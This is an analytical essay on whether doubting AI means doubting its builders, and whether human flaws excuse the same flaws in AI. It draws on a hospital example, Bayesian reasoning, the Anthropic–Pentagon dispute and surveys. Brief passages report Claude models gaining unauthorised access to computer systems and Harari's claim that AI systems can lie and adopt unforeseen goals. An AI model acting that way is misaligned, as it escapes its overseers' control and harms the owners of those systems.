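# Does doubting AI mean doubting the people who build it? Symmetry arguments about trust in AI and in human institutions

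## The argument and the terms it uses

A symmetry argument about artificial intelligence is any argument that a person who trusts or doubts an AI system must equally trust or doubt human beings or their institutions. Most people meet it as a reply to someone who says, for example, that a diagnostic program or a driverless car is not reliable enough. The reply is that the same doubt applies to humans, who built, tested and approved the system and make the same mistakes themselves. This reply mixes two arguments. The *builder argument* is that doubting an AI system means doubting the people and organisations that made, tested and approved it. The *parity argument* is that a flaw found in both AI and humans cannot count against AI alone.

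### Bailey, Downes and the parity argument

Mark Bailey (2023) argued in *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works* that people cannot trust AI because they cannot see how it reaches its decisions. Bailey chairs cyber intelligence and data science at the National Intelligence University in the United States. The Conversation published the essay in September, and Scientific American reprinted it in October.

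Bailey starts from the idea that trusting someone partly means being able to predict what they will do. Many AI systems are neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. The most powerful ones have trillions of these adjustable numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a decision from them. Trust also has an ethical side, because people expect others to act as they should, not only as they usually do. Bailey gives the example of a self-driving car that must either hit a small child who has run into the road or swerve and perhaps injure its passengers. A human driver could explain the choice afterwards, which would support trust, but Bailey says the car's AI could not. Bailey wants people to stay involved, either by approving each action or by standing ready to interrupt, but doubts that this can last once AI systems are nested inside one another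 and decide too quickly for anyone to step in.

Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, responded by copying the essay and replacing "AI" with "humans", under the title *Why humans can't trust humans* (2023). Much of the essay still holds after the change. Human brains also contain an enormous number of connections, and nobody can look inside a driver's brain to find out why the driver swerved.

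Besides changing the noun, Downes altered the passages where Bailey had claimed a difference between people and machines. Bailey wrote that a human's explanation supports trust; in Downes's version, people rationalise "to falsely support trust" and cannot really explain their decisions. Bailey wrote that AI, unlike humans, does not adjust its behaviour to ethical norms; Downes wrote that "often" humans do not either. Bailey thought humans were largely predictable to one another because they share the same experience; Downes said this was true only of some humans. Each of these edits is a factual claim about people, but Downes gives no evidence for them in the parody. In a later post, Downes stated the general view without irony, claiming to be wary of any argument that humans can do something AI cannot, because such arguments usually overrate humans and underrate AI.

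This kind of argument is old. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing considered the objection that for certain machines there is always some question they will answer wrongly. He replied that "we too often give wrong answers to questions ourselves" to take much pleasure in a machine's mistake (reproduced on organism.earth). Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made a similar point in May 2025 about hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods confidently. "Humans do that a lot," he said, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025).

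With the flaw left open, the parity argument goes like this:

1. AI systems have a certain flaw.
2. Humans have the same flaw.
3. If AI and humans share a flaw, that flaw is no reason to trust AI less than humans.
4. So this flaw is no reason to trust AI less than humans.

In the exchange between Bailey and Downes, the flaw is opacity. Philosophers call this version of the argument the double standard argument, and they dispute whether there really is a double standard.

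The argument concludes only that AI and humans should be treated alike with respect to the flaw. Deciding how to treat them requires another premise. If people are right to trust each other despite being opaque, then opacity doesn't rule out trusting AI. If instead nobody should trust what nobody understands, then people should trust humans less. Downes's title expresses the second conclusion, although a reader may well take it as a reductio and infer that, because hardly anyone will give up trusting people, something must be wrong with Bailey's standard.

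Writers who favour AI usually use the symmetry argument to call for more trust in it. Slotkin (2026) makes this case for driverless cars in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. *The impossible standard we're setting for artificial intelligence*, an opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post, makes it for AI in general, arguing that people have already learned to live with the flaws of human intelligence.

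### The hospital's tool and the builder argument

A different, invented example illustrates the builder argument. A hospital's program for finding fractures in X-rays finds nothing wrong with a patient's wrist. She asks for a second opinion because software like that makes mistakes. The doctor replies that the hospital's own radiologists tested the program and its safety board approved it, so if she doubts the program, she doubts the hospital. When she says she has nothing against the hospital, the doctor says that she should then have nothing against the program, because the same people chose the anaesthetic for her last operation and she didn't argue about that.

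Nothing in this exchange concerns whether radiologists also miss fractures. The doctor is relying on where the program came from:

1. The hospital's staff tested the program and approved it.
2. If they did that work well, the program is reliable.
3. So whoever doubts that the program is reliable must doubt that they did that work well.
4. Whoever doubts this piece of the hospital's work has equal reason to doubt the rest of it.
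5. So whoever doubts the program must doubt the hospital.

The argument would have the same steps if it were about the company that wrote the program, or the regulator that licensed it, instead of the hospital.

Line 2 lets this argument, too, run in either direction. Someone who trusts the staff can reason forwards that they did their work well, so the program is reliable and the patient should trust AI more. Someone who starts from a bad program can reason backwards and end up with less trust in the people who approved it. The doctor uses both directions at once, intending the patient to accept the program rather than doubt the whole hospital.

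A similar argument moves from doubt about the makers to doubt about the machine, but it rests on a different premise from the builder argument. In *AI and Trust*, a talk published in December 2023, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued that profit-seeking corporations build AI largely in secret and for their own benefit, and that their AI will therefore not be trustworthy. "If we want trustworthy AI, we need to require trustworthy AI controllers," he said. Schneier needs the premise that AI is trustworthy *only if* the people who control it are, whereas the doctor needs the premise that the program is reliable *if* the staff did their work well. A person can accept either premise and reject the other, because good people may approve a bad program and a company that nobody likes may sell a good one.

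The builder argument and the parity argument are also independent, so proving or refuting one does not prove or refute the other. The builder argument concerns where an AI system comes from, while the parity argument concerns what AI and humans have in common. Suppose the fracture program had turned up on the internet with no known author, and no hospital had ever tested it. The doctor would have no institution to appeal to, but could still point out that radiologists' reasoning is as hard to inspect as the program's. Or suppose the program had a flaw no radiologist has, such as misreading any X-ray with a particular label in the corner. The doctor could not point to a shared flaw, but could still say that the hospital had approved the program.

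They are easy to confuse partly because the same people put forward both. Downes, who wrote the parody, also gave an interview to AACE, an association for computing in education, which published it under a title about origins, *If we want better AI, we have to become better people*.

### Reliability, trust and institutions

The word "reliable" in line 2 of the doctor's argument is incomplete. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI risk, adopts an international standard's definition, under which a reliable item does what is required of it "without failure" over a set period and in set conditions. For comparing machines with people, it helps to define reliability as how often a system or a person does a stated task correctly under stated conditions.

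A claim about reliability needs to specify both the task and the conditions. A program might find 95 of every 100 wrist fractures in adults on the X-ray machine the hospital used for testing, but do much worse with children or a different machine. Similarly, a good radiologist may be a poor judge of skin rashes, and a worse one after a night shift. "AI is unreliable" and "humans are unreliable" are therefore both incomplete claims, and comparing them means little until someone specifies a task and conditions for both.

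Philosophers usually distinguish trust from *reliance*, which is acting on the supposition that something will happen. A sleeper relies on an alarm clock, and a climber may rely on a rope despite serious doubts if there is no better one. As Carolyn McLeod explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus some extra factor, which shows in how people react when things go wrong. The philosopher Annette Baier wrote that trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", whereas nobody feels betrayed by an alarm clock. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) applies Baier's own example to AI. In that example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours set their day by his regular habits. If Kant had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed in him, but he would not have let them down, because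 he had never agreed to keep time for them.

Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. Baier thought it was goodwill towards the person who trusts. Russell Hardin thought it was the trusted person's interest in keeping up the relationship, which leads them to take the other's interests into account. Katherine Hawley thought that to trust someone to do something is to believe she has a commitment to do it, and to rely on her to meet that commitment. Arguments about AI mostly use a sense of trust close to Hawley's, in which trust is reliance together with the expectation that someone will answer for the outcome.

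Whether anyone can trust a machine in this fuller sense is still disputed. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports broad agreement that people rely on artefacts as much as on other people, but no such agreement that people can trust artefacts. Some philosophers call the idea of trusting an artefact a category mistake. The symmetry arguments don't require this dispute to be settled, because in practice people can rely on one thing and trust another. In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2023) describe a "duality of trust" in which people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. In the hospital example, the patient chooses whether to rely on the program and trusts the people who would be accountable for a missed fracture.

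The distinction also applies to Bailey's essay, which uses "trust" for both reliance and trust proper. The complaint that AI is unpredictable is about reliance, while the complaint that it does not respond to ethical norms is about trust proper. A better record of correct decisions would not answer the second complaint.

In practice, trust and reliance can differ sharply. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), researchers who study people working with AI advice usually measure the two separately, treating trust as an attitude and reliance as what users do with the advice in each case. Reliance can be hard to infer from behaviour, since a doctor who agrees with the program may have reached the same view alone. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted AI little but relied on it heavily, and did the reverse with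 human experts. One called AI "terrible at math". Reasons for using it anyway included having no other help at two in the morning, and students also liked being able to make their mistakes in private. These accounts from some students do not measure how common the pattern is, but they do show that using a tool does not necessarily mean trusting it.

Seumas Miller, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Social Institutions*, describes an *institution* of the kind relevant here as a structure of roles that people occupy, with tasks attached to the roles and rules for carrying out the tasks. Hospitals, companies and governments are examples. For the builder argument, the relevant institutions are the organised people who design, test, approve, run or regulate an AI system, together with their rules and checks. A single fracture program may have passed through several of these institutions.

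An institution can be more dependable than any one person in it. Schneier gives the example of a flight, on which the passenger does not so much trust the particular pilot as the airline, which puts trained and rested pilots in its cockpits. Downes's parody makes a similar point. It changes the rule Bailey described, that a human must approve or be able to interrupt what an AI system does, into a rule that one human must approve or be able to interrupt another, which Downes glossed as "checks and balances". "Humans" in a symmetry argument can therefore mean individuals, or individuals together with the checks around them, and the comparison with AI depends on which is meant.

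### Three ways for equal error rates to differ

Reliability is a rate, and two decision-makers with the same rate can still make very different kinds of errors. In the remarks that Business Today reported, Amodei suspected that AI models hallucinate less than humans but "in more surprising ways". A household with two alarm clocks, each of which fails one morning in a hundred, can illustrate the terms for these differences.

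*Error correlation* is the degree to which two decision-makers are wrong on the same cases more often than they would be if their errors were independent. For example, two alarm clocks plugged into the same socket will both fail to ring if the power goes out. A *failure mode* is a distinct way of going wrong, with its own cause, trigger and severity. A clock with a worn-out motor may run ten minutes slow, while a clock without power does not ring at all. *Detectability* is the probability that someone notices an error in time to prevent or repair the harm. It is high for a clock with a blank display at bedtime and low for one that is ten minutes slow.

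## Whether doubting an AI system means doubting the people who built it

The doctor in the hospital example moves from doubting the fracture program to doubting the staff who tested it. An unreliable program doesn't prove that the staff were careless, because even a carefully tested program can do well in a trial and worse on other patients or another machine. The patients in the trial may also have happened to have fractures that were easy to see.

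Suppose that 90% of carefully tested programs are reliable. A patient who is certain that the staff tested a program carefully should then be 90% confident in it, so she can have some doubt about the program and none about the staff. In general, if her confidence that the staff tested it carefully is *t*, and a share *r* of carefully tested programs are reliable, her confidence in the program should be at least *r* × *t*. Unless *r* is 1, she can consistently doubt the program more than she doubts the staff.

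The opposite inference, from doubting the staff to doubting the program, is stronger. Suppose the patient discovers that the staff signed the approval form without running any tests. If those tests were her only reason for trusting the program, she no longer has a reason to trust it, though it may still be good and another hospital may have tested it properly. Doubting the program doesn't undermine her trust in the staff in the same way, because that trust never depended on the program.

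The patient may even doubt the program because she trusts the hospital. If the hospital's tests showed that the program finds 95 of every 100 wrist fractures, believing those results means believing that it misses the other five, which gives her a reason to ask for a second opinion.

The doctor's last step goes from the program to the anaesthetic. Testing software and choosing an anaesthetic are different tasks, and different people probably do them. If the patient worries that radiologists have little experience testing software, her worry has no bearing on her last operation. But if she worries that managers press the staff to sign every form, her worry is relevant to the operation, because the same managers may have pressed the anaesthetists.

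### How much a defect should lower trust

A defect in the program can still be evidence against the hospital. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how strong that evidence is. The numbers here are invented. Call the hospital *sound* if it tests programs competently and reports the results honestly, and suppose the patient starts out 80% confident that it is sound. Suppose also that a program it approves has a probability of 0.1 of containing a serious defect if the hospital is sound, and 0.5 if it is not. Then someone finds a defect:

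P(sound, given the defect) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

Her confidence in the hospital falls by almost half, so here the doctor has a point. But suppose the task is so hard that even a sound hospital has a 0.4 probability of approving a defective program, while the figure for an unsound one is still 0.5:

P(sound, given the defect) = (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.32 / 0.42 ≈ 0.76

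The defect is now very weak evidence that the hospital is bad, since a good hospital was almost as likely to produce it. But the program is just as defective as before, so the patient should be just as unwilling to rely on it.

Who reveals the defect also matters. Suppose a sound hospital with a defective program discloses the defect itself with probability 0.9, and an unsound one does so with probability 0.2. If the hospital discloses the defect in the hard task, the patient's confidence in the hospital rises from 0.8 to 0.288 / 0.308, or about 0.94. She has learned that the program is defective, and she has good reason to trust the hospital more. The table adds the case in which the hospital keeps quiet and someone else finds the defect.

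| What the patient learns | Easier task (defect probability 0.1 if sound, 0.5 if not) | Hard task (0.4 if sound, 0.5 if not) |
|---|---|---|
| There is a defect | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| There is a defect, and the hospital disclosed it | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| There is a defect, and the hospital kept quiet about it | 0.09 | 0.29 |

With these numbers, keeping quiet reduces trust in the hospital far more than the defect does. Cruise, a driverless taxi company, got into this kind of trouble with regulators. The builder argument depends only on whether there is a defect. It also rests on a zero probability that a sound hospital approves a defective program, the only value at which a single defect proves the hospital unsound.

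With the same numbers, doubt about the hospital also lowers confidence in the program. In the easier task, a patient who is 80% confident in the hospital should be 82% confident that the program has no serious defect. If her confidence in the hospital drops to 20%, her confidence in the program should drop to 58%. In the hard task, the same loss of confidence in the hospital lowers her confidence in the program only from 58% to 52%. When even good testers often fail, knowing who tested a program is little help in judging it, and a bad program is only weak evidence against its testers.

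### Blaming the regulator

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, make a serious case that untrustworthy AI points to a failed institution. Most people do not choose the AI that affects them. They meet it inside other products and services, often without knowing, and could not assess each system if they tried. Knowles and Richards therefore argue that the public can only trust or distrust AI as a whole, which they call "AI-as-an-institution". Trusting it means trusting that somebody sets rules for AI and has the power to enforce them. Effective rules and enforcement would remove harmful AI, and what remained would deserve trust. They conclude that if people see the AI around them as untrustworthy, "there has been an institutional failure to effectively regulate AI".

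They warn readers not to confuse this institution with the organisations that produce or use AI. The failure they have in mind is in the whole system of rules and enforcement, so a patient who accepted their argument would have grounds to complain about regulation, but not yet about the hospital.

Their argument has force because approving a system is a different job from building one. A company that attempts something very hard may fail through no fault of its own, but a regulator never has to approve the result. If tests can reveal a defect, a sound regulator should rarely approve the program, however hard it was to build. In such cases the regulator belongs in the first column of the table, where a defect is strong evidence against it. The same goes for a hospital's safety board, which could have refused the fracture program. The doctor's argument is therefore stronger against the people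 who approved the program than against those who wrote it.

Knowles and Richards' conclusion depends, though, on how people perceive AI, and they give reasons why people might perceive it wrongly. They describe a public that starts out distrustful because of old stories about machines escaping their makers' control, and because companies market AI as if it were magic. Such a public might distrust AI even under an excellent regulator. They also accept that a decision-making system can be trustworthy when the AI inside it is not, for instance if a person corrects the AI's bias. They want the authorities to announce when they have found and withdrawn harmful AI, so they do not treat every bad system as a failure of regulation. This agrees with the disclosure figures above.

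A large survey is consistent with their account but does not test it. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of people are willing to trust AI systems, 43% think existing laws on AI are sufficient, and 70% think regulation is necessary. The survey covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). These totals alone do not show whether the people who distrust AI are the same people who find the laws insufficient.

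Most systems involve several parties, and evidence against one can reduce suspicion of another. Suppose the patient is 80% confident in the company that wrote the program and, independently, 80% confident in the hospital. The chance of a defect is 10% if both are sound and 50% if either is not. When a defect appears, her confidence in each should fall to 59%. If she then learns that the company falsified its test results, her confidence in the hospital should return to 80%, because the company's conduct is enough to explain the defect. This assumes that the hospital could not have spotted the fraud. If the company had honestly reported testing the program only on adults, and the hospital had used it on children anyway, the hospital would be to blame instead.

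### When the builder raises the doubt

In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, was in a dispute with the US Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself. The department already used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, and it wanted Anthropic to permit any lawful use. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Amodei (2026) refused to permit two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

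The objection to surveillance is that AI could combine scattered data into a picture of anyone's life, which assumes that it works well. But Amodei objected to its use in weapons because the most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough", and wrote that without proper oversight they could not be relied on to show the judgment of trained troops. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

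Someone who believes this statement doubts frontier AI, including Anthropic's, because they trust what Anthropic's chief executive says about it. Under the builder argument, they would also have to distrust Anthropic, which would remove their reason for doubting the AI. The argument wrongly treats trust in a builder as a single thing. A person can consistently trust Anthropic to judge its own models honestly and competently without trusting it to build a model fit to control a weapon.

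Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, replied, "You have to trust your military to do the right thing," according to CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*. This is the builder argument with the military, as the buyer, in the builder's place. It does not answer the claim about reliability, because soldiers with the best intentions can still have a weapon that picks the wrong target.

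Michael may have meant a better argument, that the military can be trusted not to use such a weapon until it works. He said the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to risk (SecurityWeek, *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*). In an account published by Pirate Wires, he argued that he could not foresee every exception a department of three million people might need. The department had also said publicly that it did not intend to remove humans from targeting decisions (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*).

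On this reading, the two sides could agree that today's AI is too unreliable and still disagree about who should decide when it is reliable enough. A person can believe Amodei that the AI is unreliable and also trust the Pentagon to test it. But insisting on a ban in the contract suggests an unwillingness to rely on the Pentagon's tests alone. Michael's reply therefore counts somewhat against the ban, but not against the claim about reliability.

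Nolan reported that Michael also attacked the builder directly, calling Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex". If that were true, a reader who relies on Amodei's word would lose their reason for doubting the AI, but also any reason to believe what Anthropic says in the AI's favour. In March, Fortune (2026) reported Michael's fear that a rogue developer at the company could poison the model. Here he moves from distrust of the builder to distrust of the system, which is the direction in which the inference is sound.

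The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts. A federal judge called the label retaliation, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. In September an appeals court upheld the label, with one judge dissenting, and found "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The label is a judgment about a supplier and does not settle whether frontier AI is reliable enough for weapons.

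How far to trust Amodei's word depends partly on Anthropic's motives. A company usually gains by overstating how good its product is, so an admission of weakness is more believable than a boast. Amodei's 2025 remark that AI models probably hallucinate less than humans fits that incentive and deserves more skepticism. But a company can also gain by understating how good its product is, for example if it wants to avoid liability, keep control over how customers use the product, or look more responsible than its competitors. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic's leaks about the dispute helped it recruit staff and win customers. He is an opponent of the company, but his claim is plausible, since more than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic. However, Anthropic was also risking a $200 million contract.

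Such a motive makes disclosure weaker evidence that an institution is sound. In the hard task, which uses invented numbers, disclosure raised trust in the institution to 0.94 because an unsound institution had only a 0.2 probability of disclosing the defect. If an unsound institution stood to gain from the publicity and had a 0.8 probability of disclosing, trust would rise only from 0.76 to 0.78. An outside check makes trust depend less on the institution's motives. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it planned an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

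### Harari's paradox of trust

The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes the reverse charge, that the people who build AI trust it too much, given how little they trust each other. In *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, a March 2025 talk in Beijing, he describes asking the leaders of AI development why they move so fast despite the risks. Almost all of them answer that it would be best to go carefully and invest more in safety, but that their competitors will not slow down and the most ruthless would then win. When he asks whether they could trust the superintelligent AI they are developing, the same people say yes.

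Harari finds this paradoxical because people have thousands of years of experience with one another. They know about the human craving for power and have found ways to keep it in check. But they have almost no experience with AI, and even early systems can lie and adopt goals that their developers did not foresee.

The two answers concern different things, so they do not contradict each other. A person can distrust a competitor's promises while trusting their own accounting software. The distrust may not be a judgment of character, because even a decent competitor will race if every company expects the others to race.

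Harari could get a contradiction by adding the premise that nobody should trust what they understand less over what they understand better. The leaders could reject that premise by pointing out that they design and train their AI but have no control over their rivals. Harari answers that a machine counts as AI only if it can learn and change by itself, so its original design doesn't determine what it will become. That definition is too narrow, because it would exclude a fracture program that stays fixed after training. But he has a good point about systems that do keep changing, and it weakens any argument for trusting them because of who built them, since even an honest and competent company can vouch only for the system it tested.

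The leaders' answers do conflict in another way. In the first, they admit to moving faster and spending less on safety than they think best. In the second, they say they could trust the AI built under those conditions. This is still not a contradiction, because the AI might turn out well anyway, but by their own account their confidence rests on less careful work than it should. Outsiders have a further reason for doubt, because if each leader says the others cannot be trusted, a listener who believes them all will trust none of the companies.

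Harari names nobody and paraphrases the answers, so his account doesn't show how common it is to distrust human rivals while trusting AI. Amodei fits only the first half of that description. In the February statement, he talks of defeating "our autocratic adversaries" but denies that today's AI can be trusted with weapons.

### Whether people carry trust over from institutions to AI

Some people do reason as the doctor expects. In their review *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022) cite evidence that people who lose trust in an algorithm can also lose trust in the organisation behind it. They add that trust in AI is not simply a stand-in for trust in its developers.

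Most surveys test for a link between trust in institutions and trust in AI, and several find one. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, reports that people in Taiwan with more confidence in government and corporations were more accepting of AI. It also reports a large international comparison in which institutional trust predicted trust in AI.

Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, measured the link between institutional trust and trust in AI models among 405 people in China who had used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Institutional trust here mostly meant trust in the government's handling of AI. People whose institutional trust was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average) trusted the models slightly more, by about 0.17 points on a five-point scale for competence and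 about 0.15 points for emotional trust, such as willingness to share their feelings with the model.

Comparing DeepSeek, which is Chinese, with ChatGPT, which is American, is more informative. Among people with low institutional trust, the two got almost the same score for competence, 3.36 and 3.38. Among people with high institutional trust, DeepSeek scored 3.81 and ChatGPT 3.62. The gap between the groups was larger for DeepSeek, which is consistent with trust in the government extending to the systems it oversees. But ChatGPT's gap was about half as large, although the Chinese government does not vouch for it. Part of the link may therefore come from a general tendency to trust, or to give high marks in surveys.

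People in countries with higher trust in institutions do not always trust AI more. Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026), in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, compared Denmark and Romania. In spring 2026, 67% of Danes tended to trust their parliament, against 25% of Romanians. Trust was also 28 points higher in Denmark for the government and 45 points higher for the legal system. Yet Danes trusted AI no more than Romanians did, scoring 3.8 on a seven-point scale against 4.1. The Romanian sample contained more graduates, which may explain its slightly higher score, and two countries are too few to establish a general pattern.

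General trust in the state may be the wrong thing to measure. Lucau and colleagues also report a statistical model from the 47-country survey, in which confidence in the organisations that develop AI and in the rules for it was the strongest predictor of trust in AI (a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.11 for knowledge and training). This is partly unsurprising, because confidence in AI's developers and confidence in AI are close to being the same attitude. Still, it fits the view that trust in a system comes from trust in the particular people responsible for it, and much less from trust in institutions in general.

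*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, October 2026) found no simple pattern in World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries. The survey asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity, which is a broader question than whether a given system is reliable. Of the 33,803 people who chose one or the other, about 57% said good. The best predictor of a favourable answer was a belief that science and technology make the world better. The researchers sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values and social position. In nine of them, a one-standard-deviation increase in this belief went with a clear rise in favourable answers, of about 5 to 17 percentage points.

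Trust in institutions mattered less consistently. In some groups, people who believed that institutions are competent and honest had a better opinion of AI, while in others this belief made no clear difference. After adjusting for other attitudes, having more confidence in the government than one's compatriots could be associated with an unfavourable view of AI. The group with the best opinion of AI, at 62% favourable, was secular and individualistic and had fairly weak confidence in institutions. The figure was 56% for a group that trusted institutions and joined many associations.

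Flanders and Nungsari suggest two opposing reasons people might have a good opinion of AI. Some may trust institutions to manage it, while others may distrust the humans now in charge and want a machine to replace them. The survey did not ask what people wanted AI to replace, so it cannot distinguish between these reasons.

In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024), Maria Molina and Shyam Sundar found the second pattern in one setting. They told 676 people in the United States that they were helping to test a system for spotting hate speech and suicidal thoughts on social media. Each person saw a post, flagged or not, and learned whether an AI, a human or both had made that decision. People who trusted others less trusted the AI's decisions more, according to Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*, which does not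 give the size of the effect. Sundar thought this was because they saw machines as accurate, objective and free of ideological bias. Experienced users of technology trusted the AI less, believing that machines miss the nuances of human language.

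## Whether human flaws excuse the same flaws in AI

Philosophers have developed the parity argument most fully for opacity, the flaw that Bailey and Downes debated. Kevin Jon Heller makes a similar argument about soldiers, and Alex John London makes one about medical treatments that nobody can fully explain.

### The double standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, made the best-known case that critics hold AI to an unfair standard. Among other things, they criticize a 2018 report by a committee of the British House of Lords. The committee thought it unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life "unless it can generate a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. It wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent AI in fields such as law and medicine, even if that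 AI was somewhat less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues object that the people who now make these decisions could not meet this standard.

Zerilli and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The *design stance* explains behaviour by how a thing's parts work together, while the *intentional stance* explains it by beliefs and desires. If Mary's friends ask why she stayed at home on Saturday, they want to hear that she is saving for a house and overspent last week, not how her neurons behaved. Zerilli and colleagues think that judges give this second type of explanation for their sentences, and that AI should give it too. For example, a car insurer's program could tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

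Their argument can be set out in five lines:

1. People often misreport what caused their decisions.
2. AI systems can give explanations at least as good as the ones people give.
3. Explanations of that quality are good enough when people decide.
4. What is good enough for people is good enough for AI making the same decisions.
5. So AI does not need to be more transparent than people.

Zerilli and colleagues cite a review finding that publicity about a case sways judges much as it sways jurors, however hard they try to be impartial. They add that a judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may look for a precedent to justify it. They also quote a researcher who thinks lending decisions depend largely on the first few seconds and on how much the lender likes the applicant. People who are given a poor reason may not notice that it is poor. In a 1978 experiment, people were more willing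 to let someone into a photocopier queue if that person gave a reason, even one as empty as "because I have to make copies".

The philosopher Cameron Buckner supports the same argument with an experiment on "choice blindness" by Petter Johansson and colleagues. Participants looked at two photographs and picked the more attractive face. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch, and they sincerely explained a choice they hadn't made.

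These findings show that people can be wrong about their own reasons without knowing it. They don't show how often judges or doctors make this mistake, and choosing between strangers' faces is very different from choosing a treatment.

### Whether people are as opaque as AI

Vojko Strahovnik accepts line 4 but thinks line 1 exaggerates. In a chapter of *Beyond Algorithms* (2025), a collection he edited with Jonas Miklavčič, he argues that people respond to many reasons without being conscious of them at the time. When they explain themselves later, they may be describing reasons that really did influence them. This is plausible for an experienced nurse who senses that a patient is getting worse before she can say why. But it cannot be true of the people who explained choosing a photograph they had not chosen, and a listener usually cannot tell the two cases apart.

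Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts that people often misreport the causes of their decisions, but points out that giving a reason affects what they do next. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of work experience. If she then hires someone with even less, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. To avoid this, she has to start weighing experience as she said she did, so her explanation becomes more accurate over time even if it was false at first.

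Peters finds some support in later choice-blindness experiments. When participants saw the same faces again, they kept choosing the one they had given reasons for rather than the one they had originally picked. In a study of political opinions, people who had been misled about their own answers still held the new opinion a week later, especially if they had argued for it.

An opaque AI system's explanations often come from a second program, which alters the system's inputs, records how the outputs change and fits a simple model to the results. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity. Because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, the second program wrongly gives age as the reason. The explanation has no effect on the system, so the explanation stays wrong until a programmer notices. A human official who cited age would at least come under pressure to start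 using age.

This makes people more predictable, which is mainly what Peters means by transparent. It helps the rejected applicant less, since she wants to know why the recruiter turned her down last week. The recruiter could also apply her rule strictly to people she dislikes and loosely to everyone else. Peters claims only that people are *sometimes* more transparent than AI. He accepts that people fail to live up to their stated reasons and absorb prejudices from those around them, and he knows of no study that directly compares how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) even defends the use of opaque AI in science and accuses a critic of overlooking how similar human opacity is.

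The contrast also depends on the decision and the explanation coming from different programs. When a chatbot writes out reasons before its answer, the same model produces both, and the reasons can influence the answer. They usually have no effect on what it tells the next user, though. A bank could supply the missing pressure by regularly testing whether its program behaves as the explanations predict, and repairing it when it does not. Peters compares a single person with a single AI system, so his argument does not rule this out.

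In 2022 the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh gave two arguments for holding algorithms to a higher standard, one of them against line 2. They imagine a neural network that detects dogs in pictures by doing arithmetic on the colours of pixels, such as raising one value to the seventh power and dividing by the cube of another. The result corresponds to no belief about dogs, so nobody can turn it into the kind of reason Mary gives. A second program could produce an approximate reason, but nobody could check whether it matched what the network had done.

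But line 2 compares AI's explanations with the ones people actually give, and nobody can check those against the brain either. Günther and Kasirzadeh's example is evidence against line 2 only if people's reports match the real causes more closely than the second program's do, and the reports of the participants in the photograph experiment clearly did not.

### Whether equal opacity calls for equal standards

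Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument concerns line 4. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed and killed 189 people after a faulty sensor led the aircraft's stability system to push the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and acted sensibly on that belief. This explanation omits the fact investigators most needed to know, that the design relied heavily on one sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people should sometimes demand a design explanation from a machine. In principle they would like one from humans too, but brains are harder to understand than most algorithms and much harder to redesign. People are also more responsible for what they design than for what other people decide.

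The example is persuasive for engineered systems whose designers can say what each part does. It is weaker for a large neural network, where knowing the number of layers does not explain a particular answer. Even so, a hospital can find out what data a fracture-detection program was trained on, which inputs it depends on and what happens when one of them fails, but it cannot get a comparable specification for a radiologist. So there is a good case for requiring more information about the program than about the radiologist, wherever it can be obtained with reasonable effort.

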